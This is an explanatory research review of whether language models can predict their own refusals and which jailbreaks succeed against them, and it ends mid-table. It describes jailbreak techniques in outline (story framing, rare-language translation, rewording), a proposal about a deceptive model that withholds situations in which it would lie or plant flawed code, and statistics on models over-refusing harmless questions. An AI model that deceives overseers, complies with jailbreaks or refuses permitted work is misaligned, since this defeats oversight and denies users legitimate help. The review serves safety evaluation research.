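# Whether language models can predict which harmful prompts and jailbreaks will succeed against them

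## The question put to the model, and how its answer is scored

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting how a given text continues. Chat assistants such as Claude, GPT and Llama are language models that their developers have trained further to answer requests. In the safety part of this training, developers reward the model for refusing harmful requests, such as for help building a bomb or defrauding a pensioner, and for complying with nearly all others. Safety training makes compliance with harmful requests rare but doesn't eliminate it, and many people have worked on ways to increase it. A jailbreak is a prompt that wraps or rewords a harmful request so that a model trained to refuse it complies. Some jailbreaks set the request inside a story, some translate it into a language that is scarce in the training data, and some append strings of characters found by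 a computer search.

To test whether a model can predict which of these prompts will work on it, an evaluator shows it a prompt and asks what it would do, then sends it the prompt for real and compares the response with the prediction. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the right question to ask and deciding what the model actually did.

### Three questions that sound alike

An experimenter can ask a model whether a prompt is harmful, whether a model should refuse it, or whether this model will comply with it. These questions can have different answers. For example, a model could reasonably say that a request for a long passage from a novel still in copyright is hardly harmful, since nobody gets hurt, yet the standard collections of harmful test prompts include such requests among those a model should refuse. Whether a model complies can also vary when the same prompt is repeated. Larsen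 (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent prompts from two such collections to small open models twenty times each, and one request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three complete ones.

Models can also refuse requests that seem harmless, for no apparent good reason. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine commercial models for opinions such as which advertising agency is the most complacent about its known problems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 answered only 29.3% of the time.

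Test sets blur the distinction further because a list of harmful prompts can include harmless ones. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 prompts and found that it included a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten prompts listed as forbidden political activity, they judged that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two clearly broke no rule. A model that says it would answer those two, and does, has predicted its own behavior correctly even though the prompts are listed as forbidden.

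A model can be asked whether a prompt is harmful (a harm judgement) or whether it would comply with the prompt (a compliance forecast). An experimenter can check the forecast, but not the harm judgement, by sending the model the prompt. Good harm judgements don't guarantee good forecasts, since models sometimes call a jailbreak harmful and then obey it.

### Why anyone wants the forecast

In 2025 three safety researchers, Irving, Bloom and Korbak, described a problem they called eliciting bad contexts. An AI agent may behave well in its current situation but in some sense know of a related situation in which it would have lied, or planted a flaw in the code it was writing. The task is to extract that related situation from the model. This is attractive partly because anyone can verify an answer by running the same model on the proposed text and reading the output. The researchers presumed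 that finding the text would require access to the model's internals, since a deceptive model could withhold it.

All of this assumes that the model knows which situations would make it misbehave. A commenter on the proposal doubted this, because a model may not keep a list of such situations and may have to reason its way to misbehaviour afresh each time. Irving, Bloom and Korbak themselves acknowledged that a model might find it harder to write out a whole bad context than to know that one exists, though they did not expect this to be most of the problem.

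A compliance forecast is an easier test of the same supposition, because the experimenter supplies the prompt and the model only has to answer yes or no. A model that failed at this would be unlikely to invent such prompts unaided. Success would show less, because the model might still be unable to invent them. Jordan offers a little evidence on invention. Asked to write opinion questions that it would itself refuse, Opus 5 produced 9 usable ones out of 40, where "usable" meant that it refused at least one of four fresh attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, produced 28 out of 40 after seeing examples of questions that Opus 5 had declined and others that it had answered. The comparison is imperfect because both the writer and the instructions differed, and questions about complacent advertising agencies are very different from jailbreaks. But the results don't support the idea that a model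 can simply list its own refusals on request.

### Forecast, fresh context, label

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) uses the simplest form of the standard protocol to test four models on 300 requests. The model reads a request, states whether it will refuse, and rates both its confidence and the harmfulness of the request from 1 to 5. The experimenter then sends the same request, as a user would, in a new conversation where the model has no record of its forecast. A classifier labels the reply as a full refusal, a partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Gondil merges these four labels into two and compares the result with the forecast.

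The model gives its forecast and its harm judgement in the same reply, so one may influence the other. For example, after rating a request 5 for harm, the model may be less likely to predict that it would comply, because the two answers would seem inconsistent.

The prompt is tested in a fresh context because earlier turns in a conversation change what a model does next. In Jordan's experiment, Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the opinion questions when they opened the conversation, 10.8% when a harmless factual question on the same topic came first, and 65.8% after it had just refused a more extreme version of the same request. After such a refusal, the rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. If the forecast stayed in the conversation, the experiment would partly measure whether the model sticks to what it has just said. But Gondil notes that deployed models often receive prompts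 partway through a conversation, and a forecast about a prompt as an opening message may not hold for the same prompt twenty messages in.

### What counts as a refusal

Scoring a prediction requires knowing whether the model refused, which often depends on how refusal is defined. Models often decline the exact request but offer something related, or give part of what the user wanted along with many warnings. Gondil counts a partial refusal as a refusal and partial compliance as compliance. Jordan counts any partial answer as non-compliance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated scoring, uses a five-step scale on which partial compliance falls on the harmful side. The same partially compliant reply could therefore count as a refusal in one study and a successful attack in another.

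Results can depend heavily on which responses count as refusals. When Gondil counted only full refusals, forecast accuracy changed by 15 to 32 percentage points for the Claude and GPT models, but by only 0.3 points for Llama 3.1 405B, which tends either to refuse outright or to answer. Differences between models on this measure therefore partly reflect how they phrase their refusals.

Scoring then requires applying the definition to thousands of replies. The simplest method is to search for stock phrases of apology, but Jordan found that this can overcount or undercount refusals. It gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, where two model judges agreed on 20.9%, because that model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. It gave Opus 5 a rate of 7.0%, compared with the judges' 11.5%, because Opus 5 refuses conversationally. Using another language model as the judge is better, but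 how much better depends on the material. On 100 replies that a human also labelled, Jordan's two judges disagreed with each other on 11, and they matched the human on 81 of the 89 where they agreed.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results. It compares four published judges with 6,642 human labels on replies to adversarial prompts and finds that, on average, the judges do only slightly better than chance. To save labelling effort, the researchers kept only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This made the test harder, because it left out the many flat refusals that any judge gets right. The result is a warning about jailbroken output in particular, which can be garbled or oddly framed, and doesn't show that judges do as badly on ordinary requests.

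#### The same prompt, asked again

Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Larsen gave four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts drew responses with different labels (refuse, partial or comply) across those combinations. Some labels still changed at temperature zero, which Larsen attributes to hardware rounding and to inconsistency in the judge that assigned the labels.

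Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, add another source of variation. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, then five answers from each chain, for up to 25 outputs per prompt. For some prompts, the outcome depended almost entirely on which chain the model produced. In one case, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00, on a scale from 0 to 1, over 15 continuations each. Such outcomes are hard to forecast because the reasoning that will determine them doesn't exist yet when the experimenter asks for the forecast.

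Variation between samples and disagreement between judges are also hard to separate. Jordan took harmless and merely controversial prompts that six models had refused once and asked each four more times. Between 1.9% and 15.0% of them, depending on the model, then drew both refusals and answers. With a looser rule for replies on which the judges disagreed, the range rose to 21.8–34.5%.

#### Refusals that the model never made

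The provider of a commercial model may run a separate classifier that stops a request before or during the model's reply, which looks much like a refusal to the user. Jordan distinguished the two using the status codes that providers return. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 prompts that look dangerous but are labeled harmless, Anthropic's classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and Opus 5 itself refused a further 6.2%. The classifier therefore accounted for nearly three quarters of the model's apparent over-caution on that test. Across all 7,664 prompts in the screening, the classifier blocked 794 and Opus 5 refused 790. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had no such blocks.

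Opus 5 might correctly predict that it would answer one of those blocked prompts, even though the user would see a block instead of the answer. An experiment that counts blocks as refusals would score that prediction as wrong.

### Attack success rate

The usual measure for jailbreaks is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts to which a model gives the harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. The name is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the rate normally counts goals, so a request scores as a success if any attempt the study allows gets the harmful answer. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 0.01, that is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 and about 98% for 392.

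The number 392 comes from a published comparison that reported 89% success for the paper's own attack and 31% for a rival, but used 392 responses per request for its own attack and one for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B, fifty times each at a very high temperature. The judge found at least one success for 83% of the requests, close to the 88% that another study, using a different judge, had reported for the best of 17 jailbreaks.

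Some of those successes may not be real. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test at an ordinary temperature, with 100 responses to each of 50 requests. All 50 requests counted as broken when the responses were searched for refusal phrases, half when a language model judged them, and about 42% in an informal reading by hand. Attacks that translate the request into a rare language had a success rate of 96.0% by phrase matching and 2.7% by the model judge. The researchers inspected 50 replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

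Even a respectable judge can tilt a comparison. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of true successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems on which attacks succeed half of the time, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on each. On the first, the judge catches 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of the failed ones, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 14 points lower, at 46%, even though the systems are equally safe.

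All of this applies to a forecast experiment too, because the forecast is scored against the judge's label. The question must also specify the number of attempts. A model that refuses a request 99 times in 100 is right to forecast a refusal for a single attempt, but an attacker with 90 tries will still probably get through.

### Hits, false alarms and two numbers

With the labels settled, the scoring comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. In Gondil's version the thing to detect is the model's own refusal. An invented example with 200 prompts, of which the model refuses 100 and answers 100:

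| | Model refused | Model complied |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: refuse | 90 (hits) | 20 (false alarms) |
| Forecast: comply | 10 (misses) | 80 (correct rejections) |

The hit rate is 90 out of 100 refused prompts, or 0.9, and the false alarm rate is 20 out of 100 answered ones, or 0.2. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the forecasts separate the prompts that the model refuses from those that it answers. The criterion, c, measures which way the forecaster leans:

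d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. In the example, d′ = 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 and c = −½ × (1.28 − 0.84) = −0.22. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. A negative c means the forecaster predicts refusal too readily. The bias here is slight, with 20 false alarms against 10 misses.

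Accuracy, here 85% (170 of 200 forecasts), is not enough on its own because it depends on the mix of prompts. If the model refused only 10 of the 200 prompts and the hit and false alarm rates stayed the same, there would be 9 hits and 38 false alarms. Accuracy would fall to 80.5%, even though the forecaster was just as good at telling refusals from compliance. A forecaster that predicted "comply" every time would score 95% on that set without telling them apart at all. However, d′ cannot be calculated directly when a study has no misses or no false alarms, because z is infinite at 0 and 1. Such a study needs to apply a correction first, and on small sets the choice of correction matters.

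Neither number uses the model's stated confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between that confidence and the share of forecasts that prove right. To compute it, the analyst groups the forecasts by confidence, finds the gap in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose the model made 120 of its 200 forecasts with 95% confidence and got 108 (90%) right, and made the other 80 with 70% confidence and got 62 (77.5%) right. The gaps are 5 and 7.5 points, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.075 = 0.06. With a 1-to-5 confidence scale like Gondil's, the analyst must first convert each rating to a percentage, and the ECE depends on the conversion rule.

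### How good a forecast can be

Some errors are nobody's fault. Suppose a model refuses a certain prompt with probability p, and the forecaster says "refuse" with probability q, without knowing how the next sample will fall. The forecast is right with probability

q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p).

This is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. If the model refuses a prompt 70% of the time, the best yes-or-no forecast is "refuse", which is wrong 30% of the time even if the forecaster knows p exactly. The ceiling on accuracy for a set of prompts is the average of the larger value for each prompt. If the set has 80 prompts that the model always refuses or always answers, and 20 that it refuses 70% of the time, the ceiling is 94%.

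Larsen's data suggest a rough ceiling on forecast accuracy for a real model. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the prompt's most common label 92.5% of the time when all temperatures were pooled, 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Even a forecaster that always predicted each prompt's most common label would be right only about that often. These figures are for three labels and include the judge's mistakes. With two labels the ceiling would be at least as high, and larger models may be more consistent.

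Sensitivity also has a ceiling when a model's refusals vary between runs. If a model refuses half of the prompts with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, a forecaster who knows those probabilities exactly will have, on average, a hit rate of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, which gives a d′ of 2.56. We therefore can't tell from d′ alone whether a model has poor self-knowledge or behaves inconsistently.

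The experimenter can get around this by sampling many replies and scoring the forecast against the majority, or by asking the model for a probability, in which case "70%" is a perfect answer for a prompt that it refuses 70% of the time. Both methods need a decent estimate of p, which takes more samples than most studies collect. With three replies per request, the observed refusal rate can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1, and a request that the model refuses exactly half of the time will get either three refusals or none in one case out of four.

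## Four models predict their refusals on 300 requests

Gondil's experiment, used above to illustrate the protocol, is the most direct test of whether models can predict their own refusals. It covers four models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and its successor Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. Their accuracy ranged from 80.0% to 95.7%. But most of the requests were easy to predict, and a rule based only on how harmful a request is would have done about as well as Sonnet 4.

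### The requests and the forecasts

Gondil assembled 300 requests on ten topics: weapons, drugs, hacking, self-harm, hate speech, fraud, privacy, illegal activities, manipulation and violence. Each topic has requests at five levels of harm. Level 1 requests are plainly safe educational questions, and level 2 requests sound edgy but are benign. Level 3 requests are borderline, level 4 requests are likely harmful, and level 5 requests are clearly harmful and come from AdvBench, a public collection from 2023. Each topic has ten requests at level 3 and five at each other level. Two paraphrases of each request bring the total to 900 prompts per model.

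The experiment follows the protocol described above, with one response to each prompt. The model has to give its forecast before its harm rating, so the forecast is more likely to influence the rating than the reverse.

Four models with 900 prompts each would give 3,600 datapoints, but Gondil reports 3,754. Gondil attributes the surplus in an appendix to extra variants for Llama, but the 1,070 datapoints listed for Llama would bring the total to 3,770. Gondil explains neither the missing 16 nor why only Llama received extra prompts. This doesn't affect the Claude and GPT results, but it means Llama's test was slightly different from the other models'.

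### Results

The last four rows of the table group requests by how often the model actually refused them across their different wordings. Gondil calls these groups safe, leaning safe, leaning harmful and harmful, although the groups describe the model's behaviour rather than how dangerous the requests are.

| | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |
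| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.51 | 3.25 | 2.40 | 3.29 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.42 | +0.33 | +0.18 | −0.86 |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.048 | 0.017 | 0.095 | 0.216 |
| Accuracy, safe (refused 0–20%) | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| Accuracy, leaning safe (20–40%) | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| Accuracy, leaning harmful (60–80%) | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy, harmful (80–100%) | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |

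All four models did much better than chance at distinguishing requests they would refuse from requests they would answer. Judging their accuracy figures requires each model's refusal rate, which the paper does not report. The published error counts and d′ values imply that Sonnet 4 refused about 235 of its 900 prompts and GPT-5.2 about 360. Always predicting "comply" would therefore have been right about 74% of the time for Sonnet 4 and 60% for GPT-5.2.

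Gondil describes Sonnet 4.5 as an improvement on Sonnet 4. It was more accurate and better calibrated, but its d′ was lower, so it was slightly worse at telling its refusals from its answers. Its accuracy improved because it predicted refusal less often. Sonnet 4 made 60 false alarms (it predicted a refusal and then answered) and only 3 misses, while Sonnet 4.5's published figures imply about 16 false alarms and 23 misses. Since both models answered roughly three quarters of the prompts, leaning towards predicting "comply" raises accuracy. It may also be better for safety, because it reduces the number of false alarms, where the model answers something it predicted it would refuse.

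The gap between the two Claude models is also probably less certain than it looks from the published 95% confidence intervals, which are 91.3–94.7% for Sonnet 4 and 94.4–96.9% for Sonnet 4.5. Those intervals are about as wide as 900 independent forecasts would give, but the 900 prompts are 300 requests in three wordings each, and a model that misjudges one wording will often misjudge the other two.

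#### Topics

Weapons were not the hardest topic for GPT-5.2 or Llama, although Gondil concludes that they are consistently the hardest. Forecasts about weapons were right 85.6% to 91.9% of the time, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 did worse than that on hate speech (82.2%) and fraud (84.4%). Llama averaged 80.0% across all topics, so its forecasts about weapons were better than its average. Gondil's claim could only be true of the Claude models, which scored 98.9% and 100% on hate speech.

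Gondil suggests that models have a clear policy on hate speech because developers train them heavily on it, whereas questions about weapons often have legitimate uses in history or chemistry. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Each topic has only 30 requests, and the error rates Gondil contrasts, 14.4% on weapons and 1.1% on hate speech, represent 13 errors and 1 error on 90 prompts each.

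### How Llama discriminates well and scores worst

Llama's d′ is close to that of the Claude models, but its accuracy is 13 to 16 points lower because it predicted refusal far too readily, with a criterion of −0.86. An unbiased forecaster with Llama's d′ of 3.29 would have a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, so it would be right 95% of the time on any mix of prompts. Llama's bias raises the hit rate to 99.4% and the false alarm rate to 21.6%, which adds about four points of accuracy on the prompts it refuses and removes almost 17 on those it answers.

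GPT-5.2's predictions separated its refusals from its other responses less well than Llama's did, but unlike Llama, it lost almost no accuracy by leaning toward one answer. With a d′ of 2.40 and no leaning, it would score 88.5%, almost exactly its actual score.

However, Llama's d′ doesn't fit the rest of Gondil's results. Llama's forecasts were right for 68.7% of the prompts in the safe group, which implies a false alarm rate of about 31% rather than 21.6%. Combined with its 98.9% accuracy in the harmful group, this gives a d′ of about 2.8. With this d′, Llama still discriminates better than GPT-5.2 but no longer matches the Claude models. It would score about 92% if it didn't lean toward one answer.

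Llama also had the fewest requests in the two leaning groups, 18 compared with 75 for GPT-5.2. A simple reading is that Llama treated different wordings of a request alike, which makes its low accuracy look worse, since consistent behaviour should be easier to predict. Gondil instead attributes the low count to Llama's tendency to predict refusal, but that can't be right, because the groups depend on how the model responded in a fresh context, without its forecasts.

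### A rule that looks only at the harm level

A model could forecast its refusals fairly well without knowing anything about itself, by judging how harmful a request is and assuming that AI models refuse harmful requests. Gondil did not compare each model's forecasts with those of another model or a person who read the same requests, but the harm levels allow a crude version of this comparison.

Gondil reports refusal rates of 0.3% at level 3 and 57% at level 4. A rule that predicts refusal at levels 4 and 5, and compliance otherwise, would make one error on the 300 prompts at level 3. It would make 64 or 65 errors on the 150 prompts at level 4, because the model answered 43% of them. Assuming the model answered everything at levels 1 and 2 and refused everything at level 5, the rule would make 65 or 66 errors in total and be right about 92.7% of the time. Sonnet 4 made 63 errors and was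 right 93.0% of the time.

Gondil does not state which model those refusal rates describe. They work out to about 236 refusals in total, very close to the 235 calculated from Sonnet 4's other figures. Sonnet 4.5's figures give a similar number, so the rates could also be from that model. They can't be GPT-5.2's, since it refused about 360 prompts.

Assuming the rates are Sonnet 4's, the near-tie hides large differences between levels:

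| | Level 3 (300 prompts) | Level 4 (150 prompts) | All levels (900 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by Sonnet 4 | 27 | 31 | 63 |
| Errors by the rule | 1 | 64 or 65 | 65 or 66 |

At level 4, Sonnet 4 made less than half as many errors as the rule, so it could tell to some extent which of the likely harmful requests it would refuse. This is the study's best evidence that its forecasts reflect more than a rough sense of harm. At level 3 it lost this advantage by repeatedly predicting that it would refuse requests it then answered. Sonnet 4.5 made only 39 errors overall, and if it refused at similar rates, it beat the rule by about three points.

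Even the success at level 4 might not reflect self-knowledge, because a different model reading the same requests might have predicted Sonnet 4's refusals just as well. This possibility is worth taking seriously because *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found across nine behavioural evaluations that models' predictions about themselves were no more accurate than their predictions about AI agents in general.

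Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, subtract the score of a dummy predictor that uses how often the model does something overall but not the example at hand. A model that does no better than the dummy scores 0, and the maximum is 1. The best of 18 models averaged 0.147 over nine kinds of question about its own behaviour, covering mathematics, coding and social bias as well as safety. Although this average covers more than refusals, it shows how much smaller a model's apparent self-knowledge can look after subtracting even a weak baseline.

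#### Why errors peak at level 4

Sonnet 4 made more errors on likely harmful requests (level 4, 20.7%) than on borderline ones (level 3, 9.0%). Gondil found this surprising, but we should expect more errors at level 4 because the model's behaviour varied there, while it answered all but about one in 300 of the level 3 requests.

Nearly all the errors were false alarms. The model's own harm rating was the best available predictor of an error, though a weak one (correlation 0.27). Gondil infers that models recognise the level 4 requests as harmful but in practice tolerate more harm than they expect to, which would also explain the 27 errors at level 3. The pattern is consistent with models predicting refusals from their judgement of harm but misjudging the level at which they refuse.

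### Requests that the models sometimes refused

Gondil's main claim about the limits of self-prediction is that models predict their refusals less well at what the paper calls safety boundaries, the requests in the leaning safe and leaning harmful groups. Accuracy there fell to between 55.6% and 78.8%, and Gondil reports that d′ fell by 40% to 75%. Gondil also found that almost no requests had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concludes that models rarely face true ambiguity and instead switch fairly sharply from almost always complying to almost always refusing.

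The design makes this last result nearly inevitable. Each request got only three responses, one per wording, and no number of refusals out of three gives a rate between 40% and 60%. A request that the model refuses exactly half the time would therefore end up in one of the four other groups. If GPT-5.2 had a 50% chance of refusing each time on all 75 of its boundary requests, we would expect about 25 more such requests among those with unanimous outcomes. Gondil mentions one exception, a question to Sonnet 4.5 about the chemical ratios in explosives, with a figure of 50%. Three responses can't produce that figure, so this request must have had a different number of responses, which Gondil doesn't explain.

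The refusal rates also combine the effect of how a request is worded with randomness in how the model picks its words. Only repeated responses to the same wording could separate the two. A model with good self-knowledge should be able to predict the effect of wording, but nobody could have predicted the random variation.

#### What 75% accuracy means here

A forecaster that knew which way the model usually went on each request, but nothing about the effect of wording, would be right on two of the three wordings in the leaning groups, or 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored about the same in these groups, at 66.0% and 69.1%. Llama scored 55.6% and 66.7%. The Claude models scored 75% to 79%, so their predictions may have captured some of the effect of wording, although each had only 32 to 38 such requests.

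A fairer comparison counts only the errors each model made beyond those of the same forecaster. The forecaster would make one error for each boundary request and none elsewhere, for a total of 75 on GPT-5.2 and between 32 and 38 on each Claude model. GPT-5.2 made 100 errors, 25 more than the forecaster, and Sonnet 4 made 63, between 25 and 31 more, so the two predicted about equally well. The four-point difference in their accuracy comes from GPT-5.2's more variable behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 made 39 errors, between 1 and 7 more than the forecaster. Llama had only 18 boundary requests but made well over 150 more errors than the forecaster.

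#### The fall in sensitivity

The d′ values behind the reported fall measure different things. In the safe group, the model refused nothing. To avoid infinite values, Gondil adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of refusals, a standard correction. When both numbers are zero, this gives a hit rate of 0.5 whatever the model forecast. Since z(0.5) is 0, d′ then depends only on the false alarm rate. GPT-5.2's d′ of 1.78 in the safe group therefore gives the same information as its 96.4% accuracy there.

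In the leaning safe group, by contrast, every request has both outcomes, and d′ measures whether the model can tell them apart. GPT-5.2 scored 0.51, so it mostly couldn't. The drop from 1.78 to 0.51, which Gondil gives as a 71% reduction, has no clear meaning. Pooling the safe and harmful groups allows a more sensible comparison, because the pooled data includes both refusals and answers. GPT-5.2's d′ is then about 3.5, which makes the drop to the boundary even larger.

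But some fall was inevitable. In the pooled groups the model only has to distinguish, say, a request for bomb-making instructions from a history question, while in the leaning groups it has to distinguish requests that it treats inconsistently, often different wordings of the same request. Gondil fairly concedes that the fall reflects uncertainty in the behaviour itself, not a failure of introspection as such.

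### If only full refusals count

The results above count partial refusals as refusals. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, well below Llama's 79.7%.

This fall means GPT-5.2's errors must have risen from 100 to about 389, which could only happen if correct predictions of refusal became false alarms. At least 289 of its roughly 360 refusals must therefore have been partial. It refused outright at most about 70 times in 900 prompts, even though 150 came from AdvBench. On the strict definition, always predicting "comply" would have been right at least 92% of the time, far more often than GPT-5.2 was.

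These results don't show that GPT-5.2 can't predict its behaviour. It was asked whether it would "refuse to answer", with no definition, and a model that plans to decline the dangerous part of a request and help with the rest could reasonably say yes. But Gondil's statement that the main findings hold under both definitions is hard to accept, because the ranking of models changes between them and one model loses a third of its correct forecasts.

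The results therefore depend heavily on the classifier that distinguished partial refusals from partial compliance. Gondil checked 100 of the classifier's labels by hand and reports complete agreement on the clearly safe requests, where replies are easiest to label, but gives no agreement rate for the rest.

Having models predict a graded outcome instead of refusal would avoid part of the problem. In one question from *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), a model predicts, before it answers, how harmful an independent evaluator would rate its response on a scale from 1 to 5. A half-helpful reply can then fall in the middle of the scale, though this method still needs a reliable evaluator.

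### Sending uncertain cases to a human

Gondil proposes using the model's confidence to decide which requests a human should review. The system would accept forecasts with the top confidence rating of 5 and send the others to a human reviewer. This looks promising for Sonnet 4.5, which gave the top rating to 85.4% of its forecasts and was right on 98.3% of those.

The following figures give the picture for all four models. The last column comes from the other numbers and is not in the paper.

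| | Share of forecasts rated 5 | Accuracy when rated 5 | Accuracy when rated below 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 65.2% | 96.4% | about 87% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% | 98.3% | about 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.0% | 89.8% | about 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.1% | 76.3% | about 94% |

With Sonnet 4.5, a reviewer would see about 131 of the 900 prompts and catch 26 of the 39 wrong forecasts. With GPT-5.2, the reviewer would see 117 prompts and catch only 20 of the 100 wrong forecasts, because the model gave its top rating to the other 80. With Llama, the method would be worse than useless, because the model's most confident forecasts were the least reliable. The proposal therefore works only for a model that has already been tested this way, as Gondil recognises in recommending recalibration for overconfident models.

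A more basic limitation is that a model can correctly forecast a harmful response. If Sonnet 4.5 confidently predicted that it would explain how to commit a fraud and then did so, the forecast would count as a success and no human would see the request. Confidence in the forecast can identify cases where the model's behaviour is unpredictable, but a reviewer looking for harm also needs to see cases where the model predictably does the wrong thing.

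### From direct requests to jailbreaks

All 300 requests in Gondil's study are direct. Some are harmful, but none is a jailbreak, so the study does not test whether a model can predict which jailbreaks would work on it. The success of the simple rule shows that harm is a good guide to refusal on direct requests, but jailbreaks are designed to make models comply with harmful requests. A model that forecasts by judging harm could therefore score well on Gondil's requests and still predict "refuse" for every jailbreak that succeeds.

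A literature search in October 2026 found no replication of the experiment and no study that applied the same protocol to prompts wrapped in jailbreaks. Newer models have since replaced the four that Gondil tested. The closest evidence comes from experiments on somewhat different questions.

Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to describe their policy on each of 45 categories of harmful request, and then tested them on 450 direct requests and 9,000 reworded versions, some with misspellings, some in dialect and some in other languages. The rewording had a large effect:

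| | Refused, original wording | Refused, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 75% |

Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the most stated rules requiring refusal without exception, in 36 and 34 of the 45 categories, but their behaviour matched their rules least often, only 25% and 29% of the time. Gondil found a similar tendency in an older and larger Llama model, which predicted that it would refuse far more often than it did.

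Some of these mismatches are not safety failures. In the religious proselytising category, for example, DeepSeek-V3.1 predicted that it would always refuse, then wrote a friendly post promoting Hinduism. The fall in refusals may also be partly an artefact of how Mittal classified replies. Mittal first searched for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counted any substantial reply without one as compliance. Unless the list of phrases covered other languages, a long refusal in Chinese would have counted as compliance.

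Zeng and colleagues come closer to forecasting the response to a particular prompt by asking models which changes to the prompt would alter their response. In one example, a user who claims to be a sports journalist asks which over-the-counter substances bodybuilders abuse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 answered all five times. The researchers then showed it three possible additions to the prompt: an instruction to format the answer as a list, a warning that similar requests had caused real harm, and an instruction to assume the worst about the user. The formatting instruction produced one refusal in five attempts, while neither of the other two additions produced any. Opus 4.7 failed to pick the formatting instruction. One refusal in five is weak evidence, but the example shows how a model's behaviour can depend on something largely unrelated to harm.

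Jordan takes Opus 5's poor record at writing questions that it would refuse as a sign that models predict their own refusals poorly. But the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't reflect as badly on Opus 5 as it first seems to. When GPT-5.6 Sol had examples but also had to vary the subject and the allegation each time, its share of usable questions fell to 22.8%, about the same as Opus 5's. With a written description and no examples, the share was only 10%.

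## Whether the forecast is about the model itself or about AI assistants in general

The harm-level rule nearly matched Claude Sonnet 4 on Gondil's requests, so a forecast can be accurate without knowledge of the particular model. A language model could forecast its own refusals in a similar way, because its training data includes plenty of text about how AI assistants behave.

A model has privileged access to its own behaviour if it has information about that behaviour that an outside predictor lacks, even when both are given the same evidence. To test for this, an experimenter gives both the same evidence, has both predict what the model will do, and checks whether the model's predictions are more accurate. The outside predictor can be another model, a person or a statistical formula.

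### Training models to predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced this form of the control in *Looking Inward*. They showed a model a prompt, such as a list of animals to continue, and asked it to predict a property of its response. The property might be the second character, whether a number would be odd or even, or whether the model would choose the option that makes more money. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They then checked the prediction by giving the model the original prompt in a fresh context.

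Without special training, models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time. But these models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, for instance by replying that a language model can't predict what it would have said. The researchers counted refusals as wrong answers, so the low scores partly reflect refusals rather than an inability to predict.

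Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned the models, training them further on a narrow set of examples. After training on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o predicted that behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time on kinds of prompts that the training had not included. As a control, the researchers trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
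|---|---|---|
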